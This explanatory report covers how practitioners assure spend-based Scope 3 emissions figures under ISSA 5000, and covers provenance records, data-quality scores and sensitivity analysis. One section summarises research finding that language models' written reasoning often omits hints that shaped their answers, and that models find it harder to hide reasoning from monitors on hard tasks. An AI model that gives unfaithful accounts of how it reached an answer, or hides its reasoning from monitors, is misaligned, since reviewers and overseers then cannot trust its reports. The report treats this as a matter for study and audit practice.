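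The company's 6,000 tonnes is outside that range. Under ISA 540, the misstatement is at least the distance to the nearest end of the range, here 500 tonnes, which is below the 600 that would matter to the lender. If the practitioner had settled on a single factor of 1.5, the estimate would be 7,500 tonnes and the difference 1,500, well above the threshold. The evidence is nearly the same in both cases, but only the single factor leads to a material misstatement. A practitioner who wants to avoid an argument with a client therefore has a reason to prefer the range.

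ISSA 5000 limits this somewhat by allowing the range to include only amounts that sufficient evidence supports and that the practitioner judges reasonable. The practitioner therefore can't extend it to 6,000 just to include the company's number. Even a properly supported range may be wider than materiality, as this one is. The practitioner's figure is also an estimate, since it relies on factors per tonne that other people estimated.

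### A worked case on electricity

ACCA and CA ANZ's *A case study* (March 2026) is the most detailed public illustration of these rules. In it, an assurance firm has to test the Scope 2 emissions (those from purchased energy) of ABC plc, an invented multinational that makes household and food products.

ABC reports two versions of its Scope 2 emissions. The location-based figure, 1.25 million tonnes, uses average emissions for the local grid. The market-based figure, 200,000 tonnes, is based on the electricity ABC has contracted to buy, 80% of which is renewable. During the year ABC stopped using one type of renewable electricity certificate, which raised its reported Scope 2 emissions by 15%. If the 15% refers to the market-based figure, about 26,000 of the 200,000 tonnes come from this change. ABC also extrapolated part of its data.

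Some of the firm's suggested responses are:

| Risk | Limited assurance | Added for reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The change in method distorts the trend | Ask why ABC made the change; compare emission factors with known ranges | Test the methods, assumptions and data; read board minutes about the decision |
| The extrapolation is unreliable | Ask how ABC did it; judge whether the method is suitable and consistent | Recalculate the estimate; compare key assumptions with authoritative outside sources; test controls |
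| ABC bought certificates late | Ask about the timing; consider whether ABC disclosed the delay | Test ABC's controls over buying certificates |

ACCA and CA ANZ warn against treating such a table as a checklist, and they use the 15% increase to show why. The firm first considers treating the increase as a matter of presentation, because readers mainly need to know that this year's figure isn't comparable with last year's. But ABC heavily promotes its use of renewable electricity, and the change affects how readers would judge that claim. The firm therefore examines further whether ABC followed the GHG Protocol rules consistently and whether it should explain the change more fully.

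The case is useful, but it concerns Scope 2, which is much easier to test than Scope 3. To support ABC's claims about renewable electricity, the practitioner can sample invoices or meter logs, which record the electricity ABC used. For the example company's steel, the nearest equivalents are delivery notes and invoices, which record how much steel arrived and what it cost but contain nothing about the furnace that made it. ACCA and CA ANZ rank direct observation and independent documents above a company's internal records, and internal records above management's word. For Scope 3, a practitioner can often get strong evidence about the purchase but only an industry average for the emissions.

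### What counts as a misstatement

Practitioners can sign conclusions on such figures because they compare them with the reporting rules, known as criteria, rather than with the true emissions. Even if the steel really caused 7,500 tonnes, the reported 6,000 may contain no misstatement, provided that the criteria allow a spend-based method and the company used a suitable factor and disclosed what it did.

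ISSA 5000 distinguishes uncertainty inherent in the subject from uncertainty that arises because the company applied the criteria badly. Inherent uncertainty, as when a mill kept no usable records, does not make a figure misstated, though it can make a misstatement hard to identify. But if the criteria called for the best available data and the company ignored its own record of 5,000 tonnes, the resulting imprecision may be a misstatement.

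An invented factor is easier to classify because the standard lists information that lacks sufficient appropriate evidence among its examples of misstatements. A chatbot's unsupported factor of 1.2 can therefore be a misstatement even if it is close to the true value, while a properly sourced factor that is further away may not be.

Under a related rule for samples, a line counts as a misstatement if the practitioner selects it and can't carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative. Suppose the practitioner selects 60 lines, with each line's chance of selection proportional to its estimated emissions, and can't find any source for the factors on three of them. Projecting that 5% onto the total gives 600 tonnes, which is enough to be material. A company whose AI system doesn't record its sources could reach that threshold even if no one shows that any factor is too high or too low.

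ISSA 5000 gives a reversed trend as a reason to treat an error below the size threshold as material. If the example company reported 12,300 tonnes last year and 12,000 this year, a 400-tonne understatement in this year's figure would be below the 600-tonne threshold, but correcting it would turn a fall into a rise. A change in steel prices alone can reverse a spend-based trend, so practitioners should probably examine the year-to-year change more closely than the total.

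Judging a figure against criteria can make assurance too easy. If a company follows a lenient method and the practitioner confirms that it did, readers may take the number for a verified quantity of gas. The standard offers some protection. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must evaluate whether the criteria are suitable, and criteria may be unsuitable if they don't lead to disclosures that help users understand the uncertainty. If the practitioner finds the result misleading even though the company followed its criteria, they must raise it with management and, depending on the outcome, decide whether to mention it in the assurance report. These safeguards are useful, but they rely on disclosure, so they protect only people who read the notes.

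### When the evidence runs out

Suppose the example company cannot show where the 1.2 came from. The employee who set up the spreadsheet has left, and the AI tool kept no record. The practitioner may still be able to reach a conclusion by finding the same factor in a published table and confirming that it fits. If no alternative test works, there is a scope limitation, which means the practitioner cannot get sufficient appropriate evidence. ISSA 5000 then allows a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer of conclusion, or withdrawal from the engagement where the law permits it.

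The IAASB has the practitioner qualify the conclusion if the problem's possible effect is material but not pervasive. If the possible effect is both material and pervasive, the practitioner disclaims, which means the report gives no conclusion. Withdrawal is for cases where, for example, a qualification would not convey how serious the problem is.

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes model texts for a qualified opinion and a disclaimer. The qualified opinion states that the report is fairly presented "except for the possible effect of the matter" that the practitioner describes. The disclaimer states that the practitioner could not obtain enough evidence and does "not express a conclusion" on the report. It also omits the usual summary of work performed, presumably because a list of procedures might reassure readers about a figure the practitioner could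 not support.

The same missing source could lead to a qualification or a disclaimer, depending on how much of the engagement it affects. In a sustainability report with hundreds of disclosures, an unsupported steel factor affects one figure, so a qualification is likely. If the engagement covers only the 12,000 tonnes, the factor affects half of what the practitioner was hired to examine, and a disclaimer is easier to justify.

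A company can also avoid the problem by switching to a factor it can document. If it replaces the unexplained 1.2 with 1.1 from a published table, the estimate falls to 5,500 tonnes and the practitioner has something to check. If the true value is 7,500 tonnes, the new figure is better supported but less accurate. This is a drawback of judging estimates by their evidence, but I would not want auditors to accept undocumented numbers just because some of them might be right.

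Missing supplier data does not automatically create a scope limitation, because the criteria may let a company use industry averages after making reasonable efforts to get better information. The practitioner then needs evidence that the company made those efforts and chose the averages properly. Under ISSA 5000, difficulty getting information from suppliers does not reduce the practitioner's responsibility to obtain sufficient evidence for the conclusion.

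### What the assurance report tells a reader

If there are significant limits on measurement, the assurance report must describe them under the heading "Inherent Limitations in Preparing the Sustainability Information". ISSA 5000 uses Scope 3 emissions as an example, because information from the value chain is less available and less precise than a company's own. The heading covers the company's difficulties in preparing the figures, and the practitioner must describe significant ones even if the company did not disclose them.

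In its sample wording, the IAASB warns that Scope 3 figures "can result in materially different disclosures" from those that more precise information or methods would have produced. A practitioner could therefore report seeing no sign of a material misstatement and also say that better data might have changed the number materially. The two statements are consistent because the practitioner judges misstatements against the criteria. A lender who missed that distinction could easily take the conclusion as assurance that the figure of 12,000 tonnes is about right.

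The sample wording would also fit almost any company with Scope 3 emissions, and it doesn't indicate whether the figure could be off by 5% or 50%. A more useful paragraph for the example company would include the facts that all 12,000 tonnes are estimated from spending, that steel accounts for half, and that a 10% change in one factor moves the total by 600 tonnes. The IAASB's illustrative limited assurance report at least refers readers to the section where the company explains its sources of uncertainty.

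Practitioners give a positive opinion for reasonable assurance, but for limited assurance they report only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. How much confidence that conclusion justifies depends on how thoroughly they looked. ISSA 5000 requires a meaningful level of assurance, which it describes as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", a description that covers a wide range of assurance levels.

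For this reason, a limited assurance report has to include a summary of the work, while a reasonable assurance report describes the procedures only briefly. The standard acknowledges that the list of procedures in a limited report may therefore look more thorough than the shorter description in a reasonable one. A lender comparing two companies might put more trust in the one with the longer list, even though its practitioner did less work.

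The summary is still the most informative part of a limited assurance report for anyone interested in an estimate. The lender should check whether the practitioner traced emission factors to their sources, tested the spending data and made a separate estimate. If the report states that the practitioner did none of these, the clean conclusion mainly covers the choice of method and whether it was used consistently.

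### How auditors handle estimates in practice

Research on financial audits gives some reason to expect that auditors do less than standards say they should. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* and found that they tended to start from management's estimate and confirm its parts one at a time. The auditors did less to evaluate critically whether the estimate as a whole made sense.

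This habit would be risky for spend-based emissions, because an estimate can be wrong even when each part passes its own check. If the £5m for steel includes VAT but the factor is for prices without tax, the estimate will be 1,000 tonnes too high, even though the amount agrees with the invoices, the factor agrees with the published table and the multiplication is correct. An auditor will notice the error only by asking whether the factor applies to prices with or without tax.

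ISSA 5000 requires more than confirming the parts of an estimate. The practitioner must consider all the evidence, including anything that contradicts the company's figure, and may test whether the assumptions are consistent with one another. But the standard's main list of things to evaluate is still method, assumptions and data, which a busy team could work through separately. The interviews were about financial audits and predate the standard, so they don't establish how sustainability practitioners will behave. Since many of those practitioners will come from the same firms, similar habits seem likely.

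Auditors also have to decide what to do when their own evidence contradicts the company's estimate. In *Man Versus Machine*, an experiment by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), auditors all received the same evidence against management's complex estimate. Some were told that it came from a human specialist, and others that it came from their firm's AI system. Auditors who thought it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments, and the effect was larger when management had built its estimate from relatively objective inputs.

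The last result is worrying for spend-based emissions estimates, because ledger amounts look very objective. If an audit firm's AI system estimated 7,500 tonnes for steel, an auditor might give it too little weight against a 6,000-tonne estimate based on exact invoices, even though most of the uncertainty is in the emission factor that converts spending to tonnes.

Some caution about an AI system's estimate is sensible, given how often the systems in earlier tests made mistakes. The experiment shows that auditors treated the same evidence differently because of its source, not that they should always defer to AI. It also predates the wide use of chatbots. Auditors who now use AI every day may discount it less, or may trust it too much.

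In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on using AI in audits, together with a review of how the six largest firms certify new automated tools. The review found that the firms were not formally monitoring how the tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm cannot easily tell whether its auditors ignore the AI's warnings or accept its errors.

### When the company, the auditor or both use AI

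Much of the theory of testing computer systems assumes that they behave the same way every time. ISSA 5000 cites the "inherent consistency of IT processing" as a reason why showing that an automated control exists, and that nobody can change it improperly, may provide substantial evidence that it works. This is reasonable for ordinary software that multiplies spending by a factor, because if it calculates £5m × 1.2 correctly in January, it will do so in December.

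A language model that sorts purchases may be less consistent, because it can give different answers to the same question and an outside supplier may update it during the year. The standard lets a practitioner rely on some evidence about controls from earlier years, but only if nothing relevant has changed and the controls are retested at least every third engagement. An updated model is surely a relevant change. A practical test would be to run a few hundred of January's purchases through December's version and compare the categories with those assigned in January.

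Companies often have an employee review the AI's choices, and the practitioner may want to rely on that review as a control. If the employee approved all 10,000 lines without a correction, the AI may have coded them accurately, or the employee may not have read them. Under the standard, finding no misstatements is not evidence that a control works. The practitioner could add 20 deliberately miscoded lines to a test batch and count how many the employee catches.

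AI also makes it easy to produce several estimates and keep the most convenient. Suppose three tools give defensible totals of 10,900, 12,000 and 13,400 tonnes, and the company publishes the lowest. ISSA 5000 requires practitioners to consider whether management's judgements suggest bias even when each is reasonable on its own, so they should ask how many versions the company ran. They also need a written statement from management on whether it believes its significant assumptions are appropriate, and must consider whether the people signing it are well informed. A finance director who can't explain how the tool chose a factor is not well placed to confirm that the factor is appropriate.

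AI lets practitioners do thorough work faster. A second estimate from tonnage, for example, may take hours instead of weeks. The practitioner is still responsible for the work, just as when a firm hires an outside specialist. Auditors also have to check their own documents as well as their client's. In the Deloitte review in Australia, a tool introduced false references at the formatting stage.

If both sides use AI, agreement between their estimates may mean very little. A practitioner's model that is given the same vague ledger description of the £1m steel order will probably also code it as services and produce the same estimate of 10,900 tonnes. To find the missing 1,100 tonnes, the practitioner needs evidence that neither model was given, such as the invoice or the weight of steel on the delivery note.

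## What does a record of a figure's origin prove?

A record of where a figure came from and what people and software did to it is usually called its provenance. If the example company keeps a full record of how it reached 12,000 tonnes, a reviewer can repeat the work and find many of the mistakes in it, but can't learn from the record how much the steelworks emitted.

### One purchase line from invoice to tonnes

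The £1m steel order appears in the ledger as "processing and delivery, annual contract". That amount excludes VAT. The supplier's invoice lists 1,000 tonnes of steel and totals £1.2m, including £200,000 of VAT. An AI model reads the ledger description and codes the order as services. An employee opens the invoice, sees that the order is for steel and changes the category. Software then looks up the factor for steel products, 1.2 kg of CO2e per pound, and multiplies it by the £1m. The order enters the company's total as 1,200 tonnes of CO2e.

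| What the company keeps | What a reviewer can detect with it |
|---|---|
| Invoice and delivery note | A wrong amount, VAT left in, or goods that don't match the ledger description |
| Category chosen, and the shortlist if there was one | Steel coded as services |
| Factor, with the database's name, version and row | An invented factor, or a real one copied wrongly |
| The factor's year, region and price basis | Missed inflation, a British factor for Chinese steel, or a merchant's margin counted as steel |
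| Model name, version and settings | A change of model that shifts categories between years |
| Prompt | An instruction that invites guessing, such as "always supply a factor" |
| Passages the system retrieved | A number that is not in the documents, or one from the wrong column |
| Code and its output | Unit errors, wrong arithmetic, or numbers that somebody typed in |
| Human changes, with name, date and reason | Unexplained edits, or edits that nearly all lower the total |

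The last row is easy to neglect. Without it, a reviewer who reruns the model gets "services" and 100 tonnes, while the report has 1,200. The reviewer then can't tell whether an employee corrected the model or somebody altered the figure for another reason. A log of all the changes can also reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single line. If staff recoded 40 orders and 38 of the changes reduced emissions, the reviewer should ask how staff chose which orders to look at.

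Software has to record a figure's origin as each step runs, because a model's own statement about its source is itself model output. Nobody had checked the "manufacturer report" labels in the Eco-Amazon data, for example.

General formats for provenance help mainly when several systems handle the same figure. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes any history as a set of entities, activities and agents. In this example, the invoice, the factor table and the 1,200 tonnes are entities, the coding and the multiplication are activities, and the model and the employee are agents. Standard links such as "used" and "was generated by" connect them. If the database's publisher later corrects its steel factor, the company can search for every figure derived from the old version. PROV cannot check whether the factor suited the steel.

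### PCAF's scores from 1 to 5

Few outsiders see the invoice, so several schemes summarize the record as a score or a percentage. Banks and investors mostly use the scheme from PCAF, the carbon accounting partnership, which had more than 670 member institutions in November 2025. PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025) tells them to use the best data available and to disclose its quality. For loans to companies and investments in them, the scale is roughly as follows.

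| Score | Basis of the company's emissions figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own figure, verified by a third party |
| 2 | The company's own unverified figure, or an estimate from its energy use |
| 3 | An estimate from its physical production |
| 4 | An estimate from its revenue and a sector average |
| 5 | An estimate from the sum lent or invested and a sector average |

The third edition left these tables unchanged for the six oldest asset types, according to DitchCarbon, a vendor of emissions data. It also kept the requirement for a weighted score, which is the average of the loans' scores, weighted by the amount of each loan.

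Weighting data-quality scores by the amount lent can hide the weakest data. Suppose a bank lends £90m to a software company with verified emissions (score 1, the best) and £10m to a steelmaker whose emissions it estimates from the size of the loan (score 5, the worst). The weighted score is 1.4. If the bank's share of emissions is 500 tonnes for the software company and 9,500 tonnes for the steelmaker, weighting by emissions gives 4.8. A reader of the bank's report should ask for both scores.

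A score of 1 is also weaker evidence for Scope 3 than it looks, because a borrower's figure can get a better score for being verified even if it is spend-based. The record also needs to state which end of the scale is the most reliable. CDP used to grade its emissions data from 1 to 7, with 7 the most reliable, but it has followed PCAF's scores since 2022 (PCAF, 2023). A "1" therefore marks the least reliable data in an old CDP file and the most reliable in a new one.

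### The share of primary data

Manufacturers that exchange footprints for individual products can use a more precise measure. WBCSD's *PACT Methodology* (2025), published by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, requires each footprint to carry its primary data share. This is the percentage of the emissions that rests on data from the specific companies involved. The formula is Σ(|Eᵢ| × sᵢ) / Σ|Eᵢ|, where Eᵢ is the emissions from part i of the footprint and sᵢ is that part's own primary share. Absolute values stop carbon removals from cancelling emissions in the calculation. WBCSD gives this example:

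| Part of the footprint | Emissions (kg CO2e) | Primary share |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 800 | 36% |
| Component B | 2,400 | 0% |
| Purchased energy | 90 | 0% |
| The maker's direct emissions | 1,000 | 100% |
| Whole product | 4,290 | 30% |

Both the quantity and the emission factor have to be primary. The maker metered its purchased energy but took the emission factor from a general source, so that energy scores zero. If a supplier doesn't disclose its share, the buyer must enter 0%, which gives buyers a reason to ask for it.

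The percentage makes it harder to present an average as a supplier's own figure. *PACT*, a guide from the climate consultancy Carbon Trust, describes an aluminium can maker that sends a drinks company a verified footprint. The footprint looks specific to that maker, but more than 80% of it could be based on market averages, because most of the emissions occur before the metal reaches the can factory.

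But the share measures where data came from, not whether they are right. If a faulty meter doubled the maker's direct emissions to 2,000 kg, the primary share would rise from 30% to 43%. If the maker really halved those emissions to 500 kg, the share would fall to 21%, even though its records were as good as before. WBCSD, like GHG Protocol, accepts that an average is sometimes better than primary data. It also requires companies to rate their data on three quality indicators, starting no later than the end of 2027.

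Under WBCSD's rules, a model's output counts as primary if its inputs are primary. WBCSD gives farming as an example of a sector where such models are common, and it would be unreasonable to exclude an established tool that works from a farmer's fertiliser records. But as worded, the rule doesn't distinguish that tool's output from a language model's guess based on the same records.

### GHG Protocol's plan to separate emissions by data type

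The 2011 Scope 3 standard already requires companies to describe their data and methods for each category of emissions, and to give the percentage of emissions calculated with data from suppliers or other partners. The descriptions vary widely and are sometimes missing. GHG Protocol therefore proposes that companies split the tonnes in each category by type of data, perhaps in a table at the back of the report. Its working group also considered numerical quality scores, but 80% of the members backed the split.

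The group has not decided how to define the tiers. One version would sort data by whether they are specific to the sites where the emissions occurred, and the other by whether they are primary or secondary. Both put spend-based estimates in a separate tier. A comparison with WBCSD's measure shows that the choice matters a good deal for the steel in the running example.

| How the company estimates its steel | WBCSD primary share | Tiers based on specificity | Tiers based on source |
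|---|---|---|---|
| £5m × average per pound | 0% | Spend-based | Spend-based |
| 5,000 tonnes × average per tonne | 0% | Other | Primary, if the average is "representative" |
| 5,000 tonnes × the mill's own footprint, 30% primary | 30% | Specific, if the footprint meets the site rules | Primary, on the same condition |

An estimate based on weight and an industry average could be labelled "calculated using primary data" in one version and "other" in the second, while scoring zero on WBCSD's measure. The version based on specificity is the better guide for a reader who wants to know about this company's suppliers. The version based on source still has "representative" in brackets in the draft, and a broad definition of that word would let many averages into the primary tier.

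Companies that are "unable or unwilling" to split their figures could put them in an unclassified tier, though the group may drop this tier from the source-based version. The tier makes the rule easier to adopt but also easier to avoid. Neither version has a place to record that an AI model chose the categories or wrote the numbers. GHG Protocol also says that the type of data doesn't by itself indicate quality or accuracy.

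Most tonnes will probably fall in the lower tiers at first. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3, Discussion paper A.1* cites a 2023 survey of 230 organisations by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets. Only 6% of respondents used emission factors from their suppliers. The respondents were probably ahead of most companies, since 85% had set a climate target or promised to.

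None of this is in force as of December 2026. The tiers come from a March progress report, and GHG Protocol's standards board has not yet approved the draft for consultation. In July, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) merged the Scope 3 revision into the joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The joint standard is due in late 2028, or later if GHG Protocol adds a pilot test. ISO's experts joined the working groups only in early 2026, after the discussions behind the March draft, and their comments could change the draft. ISO's committee must then approve the text by a two-thirds majority, with no more than a quarter of votes against. Until the new standard is published, the 2011 standard and its looser disclosure rules apply.

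### A complete record of a wrong figure

Suppose the company has kept everything in the list for the £1m order. A reviewer can confirm that the steel existed, that 1.2 is in the cited row, and that the multiplication gives 1,200 tonnes. If the mill actually emitted 1,500 tonnes, the file would still contain the same documents.

Misapplied factors are a different problem, because the record often contains evidence of the error. When Parakeet, the factor-matching system, gave wine the factor for grapes, the record included both names, but someone still had to compare them and know enough to object.

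Keeping the details of an emission factor in separate fields, rather than in one long citation, lets software flag every line where the factor's region differs from the supplier's country or its price year differs from the year of the purchase. Software can't flag a steel grade with unusually high emissions for its category, because nothing in the record would show this.

### Explanations that models write

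Many systems also store the model's written explanation of its choice. This explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so it can't be relied on as part of the record.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint made a model switch to the answer it suggested. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced it.

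A purchase ledger could easily contain a similar hint. If the model can see that last year's accounts coded the order as services, it may follow that coding but explain the choice by writing that "processing" suggests a service. A reviewer who reads only the explanation would think the model had classified the order independently.

A model's explanation of its arithmetic can also be wrong even when its answer is right. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead gave the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one.

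These models date from early 2025 or before, and the rates for current ones may differ. There is also contrary evidence from Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is so hard that they must write out the steps. A long allocation of a plant's emissions may be that hard, but choosing between "steel" and "services" is not, so explanations of category choices deserve the least trust.

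The model's stated reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. If the model justifies "steel" by a tonnage on the delivery note, the reviewer can check whether the note has one. The reviewer can also delete the tonnage and run the model on that line again. If it still picks steel, it probably didn't need the tonnage.

### Why a rerun may not match

Repeating a step is a weaker check on a language model than on ordinary software. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and their answers can vary even when operators turn this randomness off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the number of requests a server handles at once affects how it groups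 its arithmetic, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a word. After the team rewrote the arithmetic to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Those were long passages of text, and a one-word category should vary much less. But a company that uses a model over the internet rarely controls the server, and the provider may withdraw the model before the auditor arrives. The company therefore has to save each answer along with the prompt. If the saved answer is "steel" and a rerun gives "services", that doesn't show that anyone tampered with the record, but it is a reason to check the line by hand. A matching rerun shows only that the model gives consistent answers, which may still be wrong.

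### Looking up a factor or writing the total

How much a record can prove depends heavily on how the system is built. In the traced line, the model chose only the category, and ordinary software did the lookup and the multiplication. A reviewer can repeat those two steps exactly, so any doubt about the model is limited to the category, which a person can compare with the invoice.

Now suppose the company gives a chatbot the invoice and asks for the emissions, and the chatbot answers "1,200 tonnes". A perfect log of that exchange contains the prompt, the answer and perhaps an explanation. It proves that the model produced the number on a certain day, but it doesn't show whether the model used an emissions factor. The company can divide 1,200 tonnes by £1m and find that the result, 1.2 kg per pound, is a published factor, but this is a new justification for the figure and doesn't show how the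 model produced it.

Emission-GPT, the research system for emissions data, is closer to the traced line. For data analysis, its language model writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, and ordinary software runs it. Ye and colleagues have the system check each request against the function's required format and ask for clarification if it doesn't fit. This catches a missing year but not a wrong one, because a request for 2019 data is as well formed as one for 2025. The factors it recommends come with bibliographic details, but those from official guidelines aren't graded as factors from research papers are, so a reviewer has less information to work with when an official factor is old or too general.

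Code can also produce a figure that is exactly reproducible but has no source. If a model writes the program, it may type "1.2" into a line and never open the database. A reviewer should search the code for any factor that the program does not read from a file.

### What to ask for without access to the files

A lender or investor can't inspect invoices and prompts, but can reasonably ask a company to publish answers to a few questions. Here are the questions, with possible answers from the example company.

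| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| How many tonnes rest on each type of data? | All 12,000 on spending, 6,000 of them from steel |
| Which factors did you use? | The database's name and version, with the year, region and price basis |
| How much rests on suppliers' own data? | None |
| What did AI do, and did a model write any of the numbers? | It coded every purchase; software looked up the factors and calculated |
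| What did people check and change? | Staff read 200 invoices and recoded one order, adding 1,100 tonnes |
| What did the assurance practitioner test? | Traced the factors to the database; made no separate estimate |
| Why did the total change? | It fell by 300 tonnes because steel prices fell by about 5%; the weight bought was unchanged |

The 2011 standard already requires much of what the first three answers contain, so a company that follows it has little excuse for withholding them. Banks will increasingly have to consider the last answer, because PCAF now recommends that they explain what caused large changes in their financed emissions (EY, 2025). Neither the current GHG Protocol rules nor the March draft requires the answer about AI. A lender who doubts that answer can ask for the full record of two or three purchases, as long as the lender chooses which ones.

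## What does sensitivity analysis show, and what does it miss?

A company that can't check its estimate can still calculate how much the estimate would change if the inputs were wrong. The result depends on how wrong each input might be, which for emission factors is usually a matter of judgement. So the calculation is much better at showing a reviewer which inputs to check than at showing how close 12,000 tonnes is to the true value.

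Statisticians distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which works out which inputs cause that uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, found that researchers often call both "sensitivity analysis", so it is worth checking which one a company has done.

### Combining the errors of three categories

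Suppose the estimate for each category in the running example has a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 50%. If errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation and 95% are smaller than about two. This assumed 50% is lower than the 80% that De Paepe and colleagues used for factors per unit of money.

| Purchase | Estimate (tonnes) | Standard deviation (tonnes) | Variance (millions) | Share of variance |
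|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 29% |
| Steel products | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9 | 64% |
| Services | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7% |
| Total | 12,000 | 3,742 | 14 | 100% |

If the three errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to 14 million. The combined standard deviation is the square root of that, 3,742 tonnes, or 31% of the total. This is less than 50% because independent errors partly cancel.

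Steel accounts for 64% of the variance, so the reviewer should ask for better steel data first. If records from the mills cut the error for steel to 10%, the standard deviation of the total falls to 2,315 tonnes. The same improvement for machinery lowers it only to 3,187 tonnes, and for services to 3,611. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* lists this among the main uses of sensitivity analysis, under the name "data worth assessment".

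The errors may not be independent, though. The general formula for the variance of the total is Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of category i, the second sum runs over each pair of categories, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. If every ρ is 1, the standard deviations add up to 6,000 tonnes, or 50% of the total. If every ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is 5,000 tonnes.

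Errors in spend-based estimates are often correlated, for example when VAT is left in the ledger. A reviewer who suspects this should look for the shared cause before collecting steel data. If the errors were fully correlated, one good measurement in any category would reveal the error in all of them, so the reviewer could start with whichever category was easiest to measure.

The assumption that errors are independent matters even more for a long inventory. If 100 equal categories each have a standard deviation of 50%, the total has a standard deviation of 5% when the errors are independent and 50% when they are fully correlated. When a company with thousands of purchase lines publishes a very narrow range, it has probably assumed independence, and a reviewer should ask why.

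### Choosing a different model

These calculations treat 1.2 kg per pound as the best available steel factor, with some error around it. But if 1.2 comes from a US-only model and a multiregional model gives 1.8, switching to the second factor raises steel to 9,000 tonnes and the total to 15,000. Davis and colleagues found a gap of about that size for fabricated metal.

According to GHG Protocol's discussion paper, the 2011 Scope 3 standard separates model uncertainty from parameter and scenario uncertainty. A reviewer can address random error in a factor with more or better data, but when two models disagree, the reviewer has to decide which one fits. Here, the reviewer can find out which countries the steel came from. If most of it came from countries that the American model represents badly, 15,000 should replace 12,000. The average, 13,500, would describe neither supply chain. If the company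 doesn't know where its steel came from, it should publish both totals.

The new total needs its own range. If the steel estimate still has an error of 50%, its standard deviation is now 4,500 tonnes. The total's standard deviation then rises from 3,742 to 5,025 tonnes, and steel accounts for 80% of the variance.

A range that covers only uncertainty in the inputs can badly mislead readers about the model. If the company had assumed independent errors of 10% instead of 50%, the standard deviation of its original total would be 748 tonnes. The other model's total would then be four standard deviations away, and a reader would consider it practically impossible. Saltelli and colleagues note that different teams with the same data can build completely different models, so one team's range may easily exclude another team's answer.

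### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others fixed and record the new total. Raising each emission factor by 50% in turn gives totals of 14,000 tonnes for machinery, 15,000 for steel and 13,000 for services. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado chart, with the longest bar at the top.

This test ranks the three factors correctly because the total is a sum, so changing one factor has the same effect whatever the values of the others. It doesn't give the range of the total, however, because it changes only one factor at a time. If all three factors are 50% too high or too low at once, the total is 6,000 or 18,000 tonnes. Changing one factor by 50% gives totals between 9,000 and 15,000 tonnes, which a reader might mistake for the range.

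Changing one input at a time can also miss interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. For example, with the £1m steel order miscoded as services, the records show £4m of steel and a total of 10,900 tonnes. If the reviewer doubts both the coding and the steel factor, the effect of changing the factor depends on whether the order is counted as steel.

| Change | Total (tonnes) | Increase (tonnes) |
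|---|---|---|
| None | 10,900 | |
| Recode the order as steel | 12,000 | 1,100 |
| Raise the steel factor to 1.8 | 13,300 | 2,400 |
| Make both changes | 15,000 | 4,100 |

The separate increases add up to 3,500 tonnes, 600 less than the increase from making both changes together. The extra 600 tonnes arise because the recoded order also gets the higher factor. Those 600 tonnes alone are enough to change the lender's view, but testing each change separately doesn't reveal them.

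Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to explain the problem. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube, with the company's best estimates at the centre, moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube, so nearly all the combinations go unexplored.

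They then reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that about a third tested inputs one at a time. Such tests are adequate for linear models, but fewer than a tenth of the models were definitely linear, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether roughly another third were. A spend-based inventory is linear if its spending and categories are fixed, so testing its factors one at a time is adequate for ranking them. It is no longer adequate when the categories, quantities or prices are also uncertain.

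### Monte Carlo simulation and shares of the variance

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. Software draws a random value for each input from a range someone has specified, calculates the total, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the totals form the range for the estimate.

The shape of the input distributions matters as well as their width. With normal distributions and independent errors of 50%, the 95% range for the example is about 4,700 to 19,300 tonnes, but about 2% of the draws for each factor are negative, which makes no sense for these purchases. A lognormal distribution has no negative values and a longer upper tail. With the same averages and standard deviations, it gives roughly 6,500 to 21,000 tonnes. Running the simulation a million times would make these limits steadier without making the assumed 50% more accurate.

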